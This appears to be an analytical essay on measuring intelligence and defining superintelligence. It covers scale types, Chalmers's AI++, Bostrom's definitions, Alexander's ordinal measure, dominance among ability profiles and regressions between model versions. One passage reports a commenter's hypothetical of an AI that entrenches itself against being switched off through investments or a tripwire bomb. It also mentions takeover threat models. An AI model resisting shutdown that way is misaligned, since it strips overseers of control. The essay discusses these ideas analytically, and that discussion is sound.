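If we take the square root of every score, the order stays the same, but the scores become 1, 3.16 and 4.47. The human is 2.16 ahead of the mouse, while the system is only 1.31 ahead of the human, so it is not AI++.

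The choice of measure also changes where AI++ begins. On the original scores, it begins at 19. If their square roots are the right measure, it begins at an original score of about 28, and if their logarithms are, at 100. Any system above the human level passes the test on some order-preserving rescalings and fails it on others.

The mouse test therefore needs a scale on which we can compare differences. An interval scale is enough, because adding 5 to every score or doubling every score leaves the larger gap larger. A slightly weaker scale would also work, since we only have to know which gap is larger, not by how much.

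In his reply to commentators, Chalmers writes the comparison as "human:mouse", which looks like a ratio. The human scores 10 times as much as the mouse, so on this reading AI++ must score 10 times as much as the human, or 100. The system that scores 20 is AI++ if we compare differences, but it falls far short if we compare ratios. The ratio version also needs a true zero. If we add 5 to every score, the human has only 2.5 times the mouse's score, and the threshold for AI++ falls to 32.5 on the original scale.

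### A fixed multiple of human intelligence

Chalmers's other definition of AI++, a fixed multiple of human intelligence such as 100 times, needs a ratio scale. If we add 5 to every score, a human at 10 and a system at 20 move to 15 and 25, and the system is no longer twice as intelligent as the human.

Ratio scales for things related to intelligence are easy to find, but they give different multiples. In an online reading group for the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a reader commenting on the post *Superintelligence 6* asked how to compare the intelligence of computers of different power. One could count how many square roots each computer calculates in a given time, so that a computer twice as fast is twice as smart. Or one could measure how many days ahead each can predict the weather, in which case extra power might add only a fixed number of days.

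Suppose, using invented numbers, that forecasts now reach ten days ahead and that every tenfold increase in computing power adds one day. A computer a thousand times as powerful then calculates a thousand times as many square roots but forecasts 13 days ahead, only 1.3 times as far. The number of square roots and the number of days are both ratio scales, because zero has a plain meaning on each. A claim of "100 times human intelligence" therefore requires both a ratio scale and evidence that the scale measures intelligence.

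Another reader proposed replacing intelligence with productivity, measured by the economic value of what a system produces. Money does have a true zero. A third reader objected that professional sport has a large economic impact without being much of an intellectual achievement, and that superintelligence might change the economy so much that today's idea of economic value would no longer apply.

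*Superintelligence 5* describes Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence is many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, though it need not be better or faster at the tasks humans can do.

The post applies a factor of ten to the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times the speed would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. The author did not see how to apply a factor to quality, partly because a system's quality can improve in different ways. Speed and the number of workers both have natural units, but only a gain in speed shortens this search proportionally.

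A commenter on the same post claimed that multiplying the number of scientists has had almost no effect on the number of important discoveries. From four lists of significant advances, he calculated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He had not put the analysis online, so readers could not check it. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. One pointed out that people judge a discovery's significance relative to its time, so they tend to notice the top-level discoveries and overlook the layers of work beneath them.

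If lists pick out the top discoveries of each period, they will include roughly the same number from each period however much science grows. Such lists rank discoveries but don't measure how much scientists discovered.

### Landmarks

A landmark is a fixed, described level of performance that a system either reaches or does not. Bostrom's book uses one such level, parity with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. An ordinal scale is enough to tell whether a system has reached it, because we only need to know whether the system is at least as capable as humanity combined.

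The table applies three tests to the same invented scores. The score for humanity combined is 18 on the original scale, and the other scores come from the mouse example.

| Scale | Mouse, human, humanity, system | Ahead by at least the mouse gap? | At least twice the human score? | At least humanity's level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 10, 18, 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply by 3 | 3, 30, 54, 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
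| Add 5 | 6, 15, 23, 25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Take square roots | 1, 3.16, 4.24, 4.47 | No | No | Yes |

Parity with humanity combined has to mean that the system does as well as people do when they work together. It can't mean matching the sum of eight billion people's intelligence scores, because adding the scores would again require a ratio scale and would assume that eight billion people are eight billion times as capable as one. How well people do together depends on how well they organise themselves and how long they have, so a usable landmark has to specify the tasks, the time and the resources.

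Chalmers's example of a being that does the Manhattan Project's five years of work in one second is also a landmark. Seconds and years belong to a ratio scale, but he uses them only to specify the task, so we don't need to know how much more intelligent the being is than a human. When he compares the being's lead over us with our lead over a dog, he turns the landmark into a gap. That again requires differences in intelligence to be comparable, and he offers no measurement of them.

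The AI theorist Marcus Hutter, one of the commentators on the original article, doubted that gains in speed are easy to separate from gains in intelligence. Chalmers agreed that the instant Manhattan Project shows the difficulty. He suggested separating faster hardware from better algorithms as far as possible, then stipulating which counts as an increase in intelligence. A landmark needs no such stipulation, because it does not matter how a system reaches it.

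Quality superintelligence can also be a landmark if we name a task that no human can do in practice. We have to choose the task carefully, since a pocket calculator computes square roots faster than any person.

A landmark marks a single point on an ordinal scale only if, whenever one system reaches it, every better system does too. This condition is plausible for a broad landmark such as parity with humanity, but less so for a narrow one. For example, a system could be a better scientist overall than the Manhattan Project team and still know less about explosives.

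### Bostrom's "greatly exceeds"

Bostrom's best-known definition of superintelligence combines order and distance. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The phrase "virtually all domains" excludes systems that are much better than humans only at a narrow task such as chess.

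If the definition used only the word "exceeds", it would require just an ordinal scale within each domain, and a system slightly better than the best human at nearly everything would qualify. The word "greatly" requires a way to judge distance within each domain. The domains don't have to share a unit, so we never have to compare a lead in chemistry with a lead in poetry, but each domain needs either a scale that distinguishes large leads from small ones or its own landmark.

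Whether a machine is far beyond humans can depend on the scale, even in a well-measured domain. Suppose the best human transcribers get 96% of words right and a machine gets 99%. The machine is only 3 percentage points ahead, but it makes a quarter as many errors. In noughts and crosses, a careful human never loses, so no machine can greatly exceed humans. "Virtually all" presumably leaves room for a few such cases.

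This definition is easy to weaken by accident. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* reconstructs Bostrom's argument with a first premise that requires only that a superintelligence "exceeds" human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. Omitting "greatly" makes the premise easier to defend, but a system could then satisfy it without being far beyond humans. Any danger or benefit claimed later in the argument would need another basis.

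Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence uses a similar word. According to *Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, such a system's performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". The definition also changes what the system is compared with. If companies and research communities count as cognitive systems, the collective has to be far ahead of them as well as the most intelligent individual.

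### When a chain must reach a landmark

A landmark needs only order to be meaningful, but a chain of ever better systems may never reach it. Order alone guarantees success only when there are finitely many levels between the first system and the landmark.

Suppose that we can rank all levels of capability, that a chain starts below the landmark, and that at most k levels lie strictly between the two. Suppose also that each system is strictly better than the one before it. Then the chain reaches or passes the landmark after at most k + 1 steps:

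1. Imagine that the system after k + 1 steps is still below the landmark.
2. All the systems built so far are then below the landmark, because none of them is better than the latest one. They are also all above the starting level.
3. Each is strictly better than the last, so they occupy k + 1 different levels.
4. But only k levels lie between the start and the landmark, so this is impossible. Since we can rank every level against the landmark, the latest system must be at it or above it.

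For example, suppose a test has 100 questions, the chain starts at a score of 60, and the landmark is 90. The 29 scores from 61 to 89 lie in between, so the chain reaches the landmark in at most 30 steps, or within 30 years if a new system appears every year. Taking the square root of every score doesn't change this, because the proof depends only on the number of levels, not on the distances between them.

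The result depends on how we define a level. On a test with 100 questions, a system that is better than its predecessor by less than one question gets the same score, so it does not count as a step. We have to assume that every successor answers at least one more question correctly. With a finite number of levels, "better" therefore means better by at least some minimum amount.

Physical limits on memory mean that a computer can run only finitely many programs. This bounds the number of levels, but the bound is too large to be useful. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ different programs of 300 bits, roughly the length of 38 characters of text. If every program could be a separate level, a guarantee of arrival within 10⁹⁰ generations would not help anyone who expects AI++ within decades.

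When the number of levels is unlimited, a chain can keep improving forever without reaching the landmark. It may even pass every level below the landmark and still not reach it, just as the accuracy scores of the test-taking chain pass every number below 2 but never reach 2. There are two ways to rule this out.

One way to show that the chain reaches a landmark is to assume a minimum step, such as Chalmers's δ, and show that finitely many steps of that size cover the distance. A defender who does this needs at least an interval scale, because we have to compare and add differences.

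The other way is to give a separate reason why the chain does not stall. If every system as good as the best human programmers could build a system beyond the landmark in a single project, the chain would only have to reach the level of those programmers. This premise involves no distances, but it is a strong claim about design ability, and "each system is better than the last" does not support it.

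A machine could also be far beyond humans in speed. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's estimate that digital components are ten million times faster than neurons. If software could reproduce the thinking of the Manhattan Project's scientists at ten million times their speed, five years of thought would take about 16 seconds, and a further sixteenfold increase would reduce that to one second. This argument doesn't require a unit of intelligence or a series of improved designs, but it does require human-level software, and a program may need many component operations to do what one neuron does. The speedup also applies only to thinking, not to physical work such as enriching uranium.

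### Gaps that no finite number of steps can close

Alexander (2019) asks in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* whether endlessly improving agents must eventually overtake any given rival. Suppose each agent in an endless sequence is significantly more intelligent than the last, and let B be some other agent. If we measure intelligence with whole numbers, some agent in the sequence must overtake B. The same is true of real numbers if "significantly more intelligent" means at least 1 point higher. Alexander argues that these answers come from the structure of the numbers and have nothing to do with intelligence.

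In his counterexample, a master agent spends eternity designing sub-agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, but deliberately keeps them all less intelligent than itself. The sub-agents therefore improve significantly forever without overtaking the master.

To allow for such cases, Alexander measures intelligence with ordinal numbers. This set theory term differs from "ordinal scale", which describes how much information a set of numbers carries. Ordinal numbers continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after 0, 1, 2, 3 and all the other finite numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. After all of those, the sequence continues with ω·2, and later with ω·3, ω² and much larger numbers.

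Alexander represents these numbers with computer programs. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and one that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. In general, a program belongs to the system if everything it prints belongs to the system, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those its outputs stand for.

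He then imagines an agent that spends eternity listing the programs that it knows belong to the system. The agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal number greater than every number those programs represent. An agent that knew only the programs for 0 to 9 would have an intelligence of 10, and one that knew the programs for all the finite numbers and no others would have an intelligence of ω.

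Suppose that the systems in a successor chain have intelligence 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that AI++ begins at ω, the first infinite ordinal. Each system is one unit ahead of the system that built it, so there is a minimum step. Chalmers's premise that each AIₙ will have a successor AIₙ₊₁ also holds. But no system in the chain is AI++, because adding 1 to a finite number never produces an infinite one. Likewise, repeatedly adding 1 to ω never reaches ω·2. This is an exact version of the worry that any number of increases by δ might not add up to the difference between AI+ and AI++.

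It also suggests defining "far beyond" using only order, so that one system is far beyond another if infinitely many levels lie between them. This works on Alexander's scale, where every level has a next one. The definition fails on a scale that uses all the real numbers, because infinitely many of them lie between 10 and 10.001.

How far this applies to AI depends on whether Alexander's numbers capture intelligence. He argues that finding programs for ever larger ordinal numbers requires pattern recognition, generalisation and creativity, since each new leap has to go beyond the methods that worked before. He conjectures that every such leap requires strictly greater intelligence. He admits that intelligence is probably not one-dimensional, but compares his measure to an IQ score, which psychologists find useful despite the same limitation. Unlike any real computer, his agents have unlimited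 time and know everything that follows logically from what they know. The example therefore shows that an endless series of steps can fail to close a gap, but not that such a gap separates humans from AI++.

### Creating a successor without help

Alexander also proves a theorem that seems to contradict the idea of an intelligence explosion. Say that agent X creates agent Y, knows Y's code, and knows that Y is truthful, meaning that everything Y knows is true. Then X is more intelligent than Y on his measure. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, gives an informal proof:

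1. X knows Y's code, so X can write a program P that prints exactly what Y would print if it spent eternity listing programs for ordinal numbers.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints really does belong to the system.
3. A program that prints only members of the system is itself a member, so X knows that P belongs to the system.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal number greater than everything on Y's list, which is exactly Y's intelligence. X's intelligence is greater than any number it knows a program for, so it is greater than Y's.

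If Y creates a further agent under the same conditions, intelligence falls again. Ordinal numbers cannot keep decreasing forever. From ω, for example, the next step down must land on some finite number, perhaps a million, and from there at most a million more steps are possible. So a line of lone creators must end if each knows its creation's code and knows that the creation is truthful.

Alexander compares this with the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can reproduce forever with only one parent in each generation. He suggests that machines could likewise avoid the theorem's limit by having two parents. If two agents each write part of a new agent and keep their part secret, neither knows the whole code. They can still trust the new agent if they trust each other, and the theorem no longer requires it to be less intelligent than they are. But if a single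 agent created both parents, the new agent would probably still be less intelligent than that ancestor, because the ancestor could work out the new agent's code.

The theorem allows a successor to be faster than its creator and better at solving practical problems while ranking below it in mathematical knowledge. Alexander says that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures, and that a different name would not affect the theorem.

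The assumption that the creator knows its successor is truthful is very strong. An agent that knows its own code can print a perfect copy of itself, which is just as intelligent. This is consistent with the theorem only because the agent cannot know that the copy is truthful. If it did, it would also know that it is truthful itself, which an earlier result shows is impossible for such agents. The theorem therefore rules out even an equally intelligent successor that the creator knows to be truthful, regardless of how hard one is to build.

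Alexander expects the conditions to hold for AI, because a designer would normally know the code of its design and would not want a highly intelligent system to believe mathematical falsehoods. But a designer can want a system to have only true beliefs without knowing that it does. Engineers who train a neural network can read every number in it and still have no proof that everything it concludes is true. If the designer does not know that the system's beliefs are all true, the theorem does not apply and the successor may be more intelligent. In the 2019 paper, Alexander concludes only that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable.

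### Whether landmarks are enough

Arguments that superintelligence is dangerous usually depend on AI reaching a particular threshold of capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, describes the risk of AI systems being "able to overpower humanity". *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, includes the premise that a superintelligence would have the means to control all resources on earth, including humans. Neither argument depends on whether the system is twice or a thousand times as intelligent as a human.

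In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) writes that humans dominate the earth because of their brains, not because of strong muscles or sharp teeth. This is good evidence that a large enough lead in intelligence brings control, but it comes from a gap between species. The most intelligent humans don't rule the others, so a system slightly more intelligent than they are might not either. The argument leaves open where the landmark lies between AI+ and AI++.

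The level of capability at which people could lose control of AI may also be lower. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* imagined an AI that trades shares and arranges its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful institutions, and a military AI that protects itself with a bomb on a tripwire. Neither would need a thousand times human intelligence, or even general intelligence. If he is right, someone worried about losing control of AI need not claim that machines will be far beyond humans.

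Some landmarks move. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. This definition depends on the size of the gap, and the rest of civilisation includes everyone else's AI systems. If those systems improve at the same rate, a chain of AI generations could pass the level of today's humanity without ever gaining a superpower. The proof that k + 1 steps are enough assumes that the landmark is fixed.

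Passing a landmark could mark the discontinuity in human history that Thorstad requires of a singularity hypothesis, but it does not show that growth accelerated on the way. To show acceleration, we would need a scale on which differences can be compared, and the dates at which systems reached several points on it.

A forecast may also depend on more than one landmark. Bostrom's superpowers include strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. A system could surpass the rest of civilisation at hacking but be worse than an ordinary salesperson at persuading people. In that case, no single level would describe its overall capability.

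## Comparing systems that differ in many abilities

The earlier examples gave each system a single score, so for any two systems, either one was ahead or they tied. We can compare systems with many abilities by giving each one a capability profile, a list of its levels on each ability. The table shows four invented systems.

| System | Mathematics | Writing | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 4 | 2 |
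| Q | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| R | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| S | 7 | 8 | 6 |

One system dominates another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Q dominates P because they tie on writing and Q is better at mathematics and planning. S dominates all the others. Q and R are incomparable, meaning that neither dominates the other, because R is better at mathematics and writing while Q is better at planning. P and R are also incomparable, because P is slightly better at planning and R is better at the other two.

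Dominance therefore gives only a partial order, in which some pairs of systems cannot be ranked. In a total order, such as whole numbers ordered by size, we can rank any two different members.

Being incomparable is not the same as being equally good. If R were exactly as good as both P and Q, then P and Q would be equally good, but Q dominates P.

To tell whether one system dominates another, we only have to know which is ahead on each ability, so an ordinal scale for each ability is enough. We don't have to decide how much weight to give mathematics relative to planning, for example.

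Real models can be incomparable too. In results published in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Erdős set of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. Astra scores lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, when the models may use tools. If these differences reflect ability and not chance, neither model dominates the other. Adding more tests can't change this, because each model is worse than the other at one ability.

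### Chains of dominating successors

Dominance is transitive, which means that if C dominates B and B dominates A, then C dominates A. On every ability, C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, so C is at least as good as A. B is also better than A on at least one ability. Since C is at least as good as B on that ability, C is better than A on it too.

If each system in a successor chain dominates the one before it, every later system dominates every earlier one. This orders the systems without weighting the abilities, and nobody who cares about these abilities can reasonably dispute the order. However, such chains are rare.

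Suppose we compare two systems on ten abilities that vary independently, and each system is equally likely to be ahead on each ability. Each system has a 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, chance of leading on all ten, so the chance that we can rank them is 1/512. With three abilities it would be 1/4, and with twenty about 1/524,000.

Designers try to improve on a system's predecessor, so each ability is more likely to improve than to get worse. Suppose that each of twenty abilities independently improves with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets worse. On average, 18 abilities improve and two decline, which most people would call a clear success. But the successor dominates its predecessor only if all twenty improve, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The probability of this happening ten times in a row is less than one in a billion. For an even chance of dominance at a single step, each ability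 would have to improve with probability of about 97%.

Comparing systems that are further apart favors a defender of the chain. Suppose that each improvement raises an ability by one level and each decline lowers it by one. An ability is then lower after three generations only if it fell at least twice, which has a probability of 2.8%. The chance that none of the twenty abilities is lower is about 57% after three generations and about 98% after nine. So later systems can almost always dominate much earlier ones even if most steps in the chain do not show dominance. This depends on the declines being accidents that later generations repair. If one ability gets worse in every generation, no later system dominates an earlier one.

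Whether one system dominates another also depends on how finely we divide the abilities. P and Q both score 4 for writing. Suppose we divide writing into stories and reports, and P scores 5 and 3 while Q scores 3 and 5. Q no longer dominates P, although neither system has changed. Dividing an ability can destroy dominance but can't create it, provided that the combined score rises whenever one of its parts does. We will therefore find dominance at least as often when we compare systems on ten broad abilities as when we divide those abilities into a thousand tasks.

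### When abilities rise together

The figures above assume that abilities vary independently. If systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, dominance is more common.

Suppose that each of ten abilities depends equally on a common factor and on a skill specific to that ability. The first system's lead on the i-th ability is then c + sᵢ, where c is its lead on the common factor and sᵢ is its lead on the specific skill. A negative number means that it is behind. Suppose also that c and the ten values of s are independent random draws from the same distribution, which is symmetric around zero and continuous, so that there are no ties. We can now calculate the chance of dominance:

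1. The first system leads on every ability if every sᵢ is greater than −c.
2. Because the distribution is symmetric, −c behaves like another random draw from it. So −c and the ten values of s are eleven draws from the same distribution.
3. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so −c is the smallest with probability 1/11.
4. By the same reasoning, the second system leads on every ability with probability 1/11.

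We can therefore rank the two systems with probability 2/11, or about 18%. This is 93 times the probability for independent abilities, although most pairs are still incomparable. The leads on any two abilities have a correlation of 0.5 in this example.

Correlation between abilities also makes a successor more likely to dominate its predecessor. If all twenty abilities always rose or fell together, it would do so 90% of the time instead of 12%. If they moved together in half of all cases and independently in the other half, it would do so about 51% of the time.

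There is some reason to expect an AI system's abilities to improve together, since a larger training run or a better learning algorithm can help with many tasks at once. The correlations between people's scores on different mental tests, which are the basis for *g*, are weaker evidence because they come from differences between brains that share a basic design.

### Dominating successors that never dominate humans

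Even if each system in a chain beats the previous one on every ability, the chain may never surpass humans on all of them. Suppose that humans score 5 on each of three abilities, and that the n-th system scores 5 + n on the first two and 3 − 1/n on the third.

| | First ability | Second ability | Third ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Generation 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Generation 2 | 7 | 7 | 2.5 |
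| Generation 10 | 15 | 15 | 2.9 |
| Generation 100 | 105 | 105 | 2.99 |

Each system is better than its predecessor at all three abilities. Scores on the first two rise without limit along the chain, while scores on the third approach 3 but never reach it. No system in the chain dominates humans or is dominated by them. An order-preserving rescaling of the third ability can't change this, because it keeps the human score above every system's score.

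Once one system dominates humans, every successor that dominates that system also dominates humans, just as on a single scale. But the first such system is much harder to build when many abilities are compared. A system can also be far ahead of humans on most abilities without being AI+ in this sense.

If each ability has only finitely many levels, a chain that continues for long enough must dominate humans, but this may take many more steps than it would with a single ability. A successor that improves one ability and leaves the others unchanged still dominates its predecessor, so one ability can stay below human level until all the others have reached their maximum. Suppose that every ability has levels 1 to 10, that humans are at level 5 on everything, and that the first system is at level 1 on everything. With a single ability, four steps are enough. With three, nine steps could raise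 the first ability to 10, nine more the second, and three more could raise the third to 4, so only the 22nd step is certain to produce a system that is at least level with humans on everything. With twenty abilities, it could take 175 steps.

No one person is best at everything, so under dominance there may be no "most intelligent human" for AI+ to surpass. The best mathematician and the best novelist, for example, are probably incomparable. One could instead combine the best human performance on each ability into one imaginary person, but matching that person would be much harder than beating any actual one.

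### The case against a single line of intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), rejects the "linear model", the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, even roughly, from less to more intelligent. In a summary of the paper, they illustrate the model with a familiar ranking in which frogs are smarter than nematodes, cats smarter than frogs, and apes smarter than cats. "Linear" describes the ranking, not the speed of progress. A forecast that intelligence will grow exponentially also relies on the linear model, because it requires plotting a single quantity over time.

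Their first objection is to the linear model's use of the human level as a landmark. That landmark shifts. For example, people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines mastered it. It is also hard to justify making humans the standard when apes presumably have general intelligence too. Humans learn language easily but find abstract logic difficult and have a very small working memory, so a standard based on human performance favours whatever our species happens to be good at.

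The human level is also vague, because we would have to decide how much each ability counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine dividing all cognitive work into types of task, giving each type a weight and combining the results into one score. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another about as plausible would give a very different result. In the first table, for example, Q's three scores add up to 15 and R's to 14, but if writing counts double, Q gets 19 and R gets 21.

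Their deeper objection is that the score may not reflect any single property. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of both. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weight them all. Humans succeed in only a small part of the range. We can't detect electric fields in water, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

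The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI systems, chiefly chatbots, that are far better than humans at some things and worse at others. She argues that even if chatbots' weaknesses were fixed, they would have to be "dumbed down" to match a normal human on ordinary tasks. Anyone waiting for humanlike AI as a sign that superintelligence is close could therefore be caught off guard. Some of the chatbots Schneider mentions, such as Llama 2, are now several generations old, so their particular weaknesses are poor evidence about current systems. Her point about humanlike AI still holds as long as the ability profiles of AI systems and humans differ greatly.

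On a single scale, AI that progresses from below human level to above it must at some point equal humans overall, even if its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where every hiker passes the three-quarter mark, though by different paths. They deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. When systems are compared by their profiles of abilities, successive generations can go from being dominated by humans to dominating them without any generation being equal to humans. Many generations in between may be incomparable with us, better at some abilities and worse at others.

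They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines abilities in patterns that we don't recognise. This limits what a single test can prove. Image classifiers can mislabel images after changes that people cannot see, and some critics conclude that the classifiers have no real grasp of what they classify. On the linear model, a mistake that no human would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, would place a system far below us, but on a profile of abilities it shows a weakness at one task. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Likewise, an above-average IQ score does not show that an AI system is as broadly capable as a human. At best, IQ scores correlate with a wider set of abilities in humans.

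The argument against precise overall scores is convincing, but it does not show that every overall comparison is arbitrary. If one system dominates another, it scores higher under every weighting that gives each ability a positive weight. Near-dominance can be almost as clear. If a system scored 100, 100 and 4.9 where humans score 5, 5 and 5, humans would come out ahead only under a weighting that ignored almost everything except the third ability. The authors make a similar judgement when they write that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". The choice of weighting matters mostly for systems with both large strengths and large weaknesses, and the authors expect AI systems to be like that.

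They also predict that humans will keep some advantages for as long as our architecture differs from that of AI, so they consider savant systems much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at virtually everything. A difference in architecture is a good reason to expect a different ability profile, but a weaker reason to expect AI to stay below us in any ability, since two very different machines can both be better than a person at every task on a list. The prediction is most plausible when the list is long and detailed, because it then includes more tasks at which humans might still be ahead.

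Others also doubt that a single scale is adequate. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on the alien character of large language models, reports the view that systems can exceed humans on some dimensions while remaining different on others. It also notes that a radically non-human system can be compared with people on dimensions such as planning, learning and scientific ability. Comparing profiles does this without settling whether the dimensions can be combined.

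### Whether Bostrom assumes a total order

The philosopher Vincent Müller made a similar criticism of two writers on superintelligence, Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, he wrote that both "seem to assume" that intelligence is one-dimensional and that intelligent agents are totally ordered. He added that neither discusses intelligence at any length in his books. The revised entry, written in early 2026, no longer includes this criticism in its section on superintelligence.

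Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not need a total order, because it compares a system with humans one domain at a time. This test is close to dominance, but it requires a larger margin and permits a few exceptions. Two systems could both meet the definition and still be incomparable with each other. Bostrom also recognises that something can surpass people in one ability without surpassing them in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote him as saying that bats are better than people at interpreting sonar and calculators are better at arithmetic.

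His account of how AI will get there is harder to defend. He describes a machine that starts far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability", reaches approximate parity with it, and later reaches parity with all of humanity combined. He can avoid choosing a metric only if all reasonable metrics agree. They may well agree about a system that is far below or far above humans, but in between, AI might reach parity on one metric many generations before it does on another. There would then be no single moment of parity from which to time the rest of the process.

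Bostrom's thesis about goals also sounds one-dimensional, but its wording alone does not commit him to a total order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", and he then refers to "any level of intelligence". Both phrases suggest a single scale. The thesis could be restated for profiles of abilities, as the claim that more or less any profile can go with more or less any goal.

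Kurzweil expects narrow AI to become "less narrow" as its domains widen. Widening gives a partial order of systems by breadth. A system that can do everything an older one can, and more, is broader, but we can't rank two systems this way if each does something the other can't. If a new system lost an old skill but gained ten new ones, we could call it broader only by counting the skills.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* accuses Bostrom of changing what he means by intelligence partway through his argument. To show that a superintelligence would be better than humans at building AI, he treats intelligence as the ability to do nearly everything humans can do, which includes building AI. To show that it would then improve exponentially, he treats intelligence as one quantity whose growth depends on its current size. The critic argues that if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities,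 there is no single variable to put into the growth equation.

A commenter on the post called the single quantity "a red herring", because an AI could improve itself on several variables at once. This is mathematically correct. Suppose a system has two abilities, coding and reasoning, and each new system's score on both is the sum of its predecessor's two scores. If the first system scores 1 on coding and 3 on reasoning, the next scores 4 on both, and both scores double in each generation after that, to 8 and then 16. Each system scores higher than the last on both abilities, and nobody has had to define overall intelligence.

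To apply the growth equation to several abilities, we need a scale for each ability on which we can add, and we need to know how much each ability contributes to improving the others. If a third ability contributes to the first two but nothing improves it, the system's abilities become increasingly uneven. The critic was too strict in demanding a single variable, but the claim that all the abilities will grow together still requires evidence about each of them.

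Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence also raises the question of whether systems with different abilities can be ranked. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he holds that the three forms are good at different kinds of task, and so differ in what he calls "direct reach". He therefore doesn't seem to place every intelligence on one scale. *Superintelligence 5* still tries to rank two of the forms, in effect claiming that one dominates the other. It suggests that a speed superintelligence can do anything a comparable collective one can, at least as well, because a collective has to divide its tasks into parts and spend effort on communication. It considers a possible exception, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but replies that a single fast system could also use different approaches at different times.

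Bostrom adds that each form could eventually create the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach". This may be the best answer to the worry about missing abilities. A system that is poor at persuasion but very good at engineering might build another system that is good at persuasion, so its weakness would be temporary. In the chain that never gets past 3 on the third ability, however, every generation builds the best successor it can, and the third ability still doesn't improve enough. To rule out such a chain, the designers must be better than humans at design in general and must also be good enough at building the particular ability they lack.

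## When a successor gains some abilities and loses others

The test results that developers publish for a new AI model often show that it is worse than its predecessor at a few things, even though developers usually present it as better. Claude Opus 4.7, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, solved more programming problems than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, but was much worse at finding particular items in very long texts. Calling the newer model "better overall" therefore requires a way to weigh the gain against the loss.

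### Regressions between consecutive models

A regression is a loss of ability from one model to the next. The figures below come from *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blog post about Anthropic's report of the model's test results. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 80.8% | 87.6% | +6.8 |
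| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing software, harder problems | 53.4% | 64.3% | +10.9 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 83.7% | 79.3% | −4.4 |
| DeepSearchQA | Research in many steps | 91.3% | 89.1% | −2.2 |
| MRCR v2 | Retrieval from 256,000 tokens | 91.9% | 59.2% | −32.7 |
| MRCR v2 | Retrieval from 1 million tokens | 78.3% | 32.2% | −46.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Visual puzzles | 93.0% | 92.0% | −1.0 |

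The post's table comes from a search for regressions, so it makes them seem more common than they were. The retrieval losses are still very large. The technology site All Things How advised teams that work with large documents to test both models before switching.

Some losses are temporary. Anthropic later reran Opus 4.7 on BrowseComp with a slightly different set-up and got 79.8%. The next model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 84.3%, about the same as Opus 4.6.

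Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 compares it with Opus 4.7 on 20 measures, and the newer model is ahead on 19. The exception is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where the score fell from 94.2% to 93.6%, a difference of about one question. Opus 4.7's score on another test, Humanity's Last Exam, changed by a similar amount when only the effort setting changed. According to All Things How, it scored 55.4% at its second-highest level of effort and 54.7% at its highest. The drop on GPQA Diamond is therefore weak evidence that the newer model knows less science.

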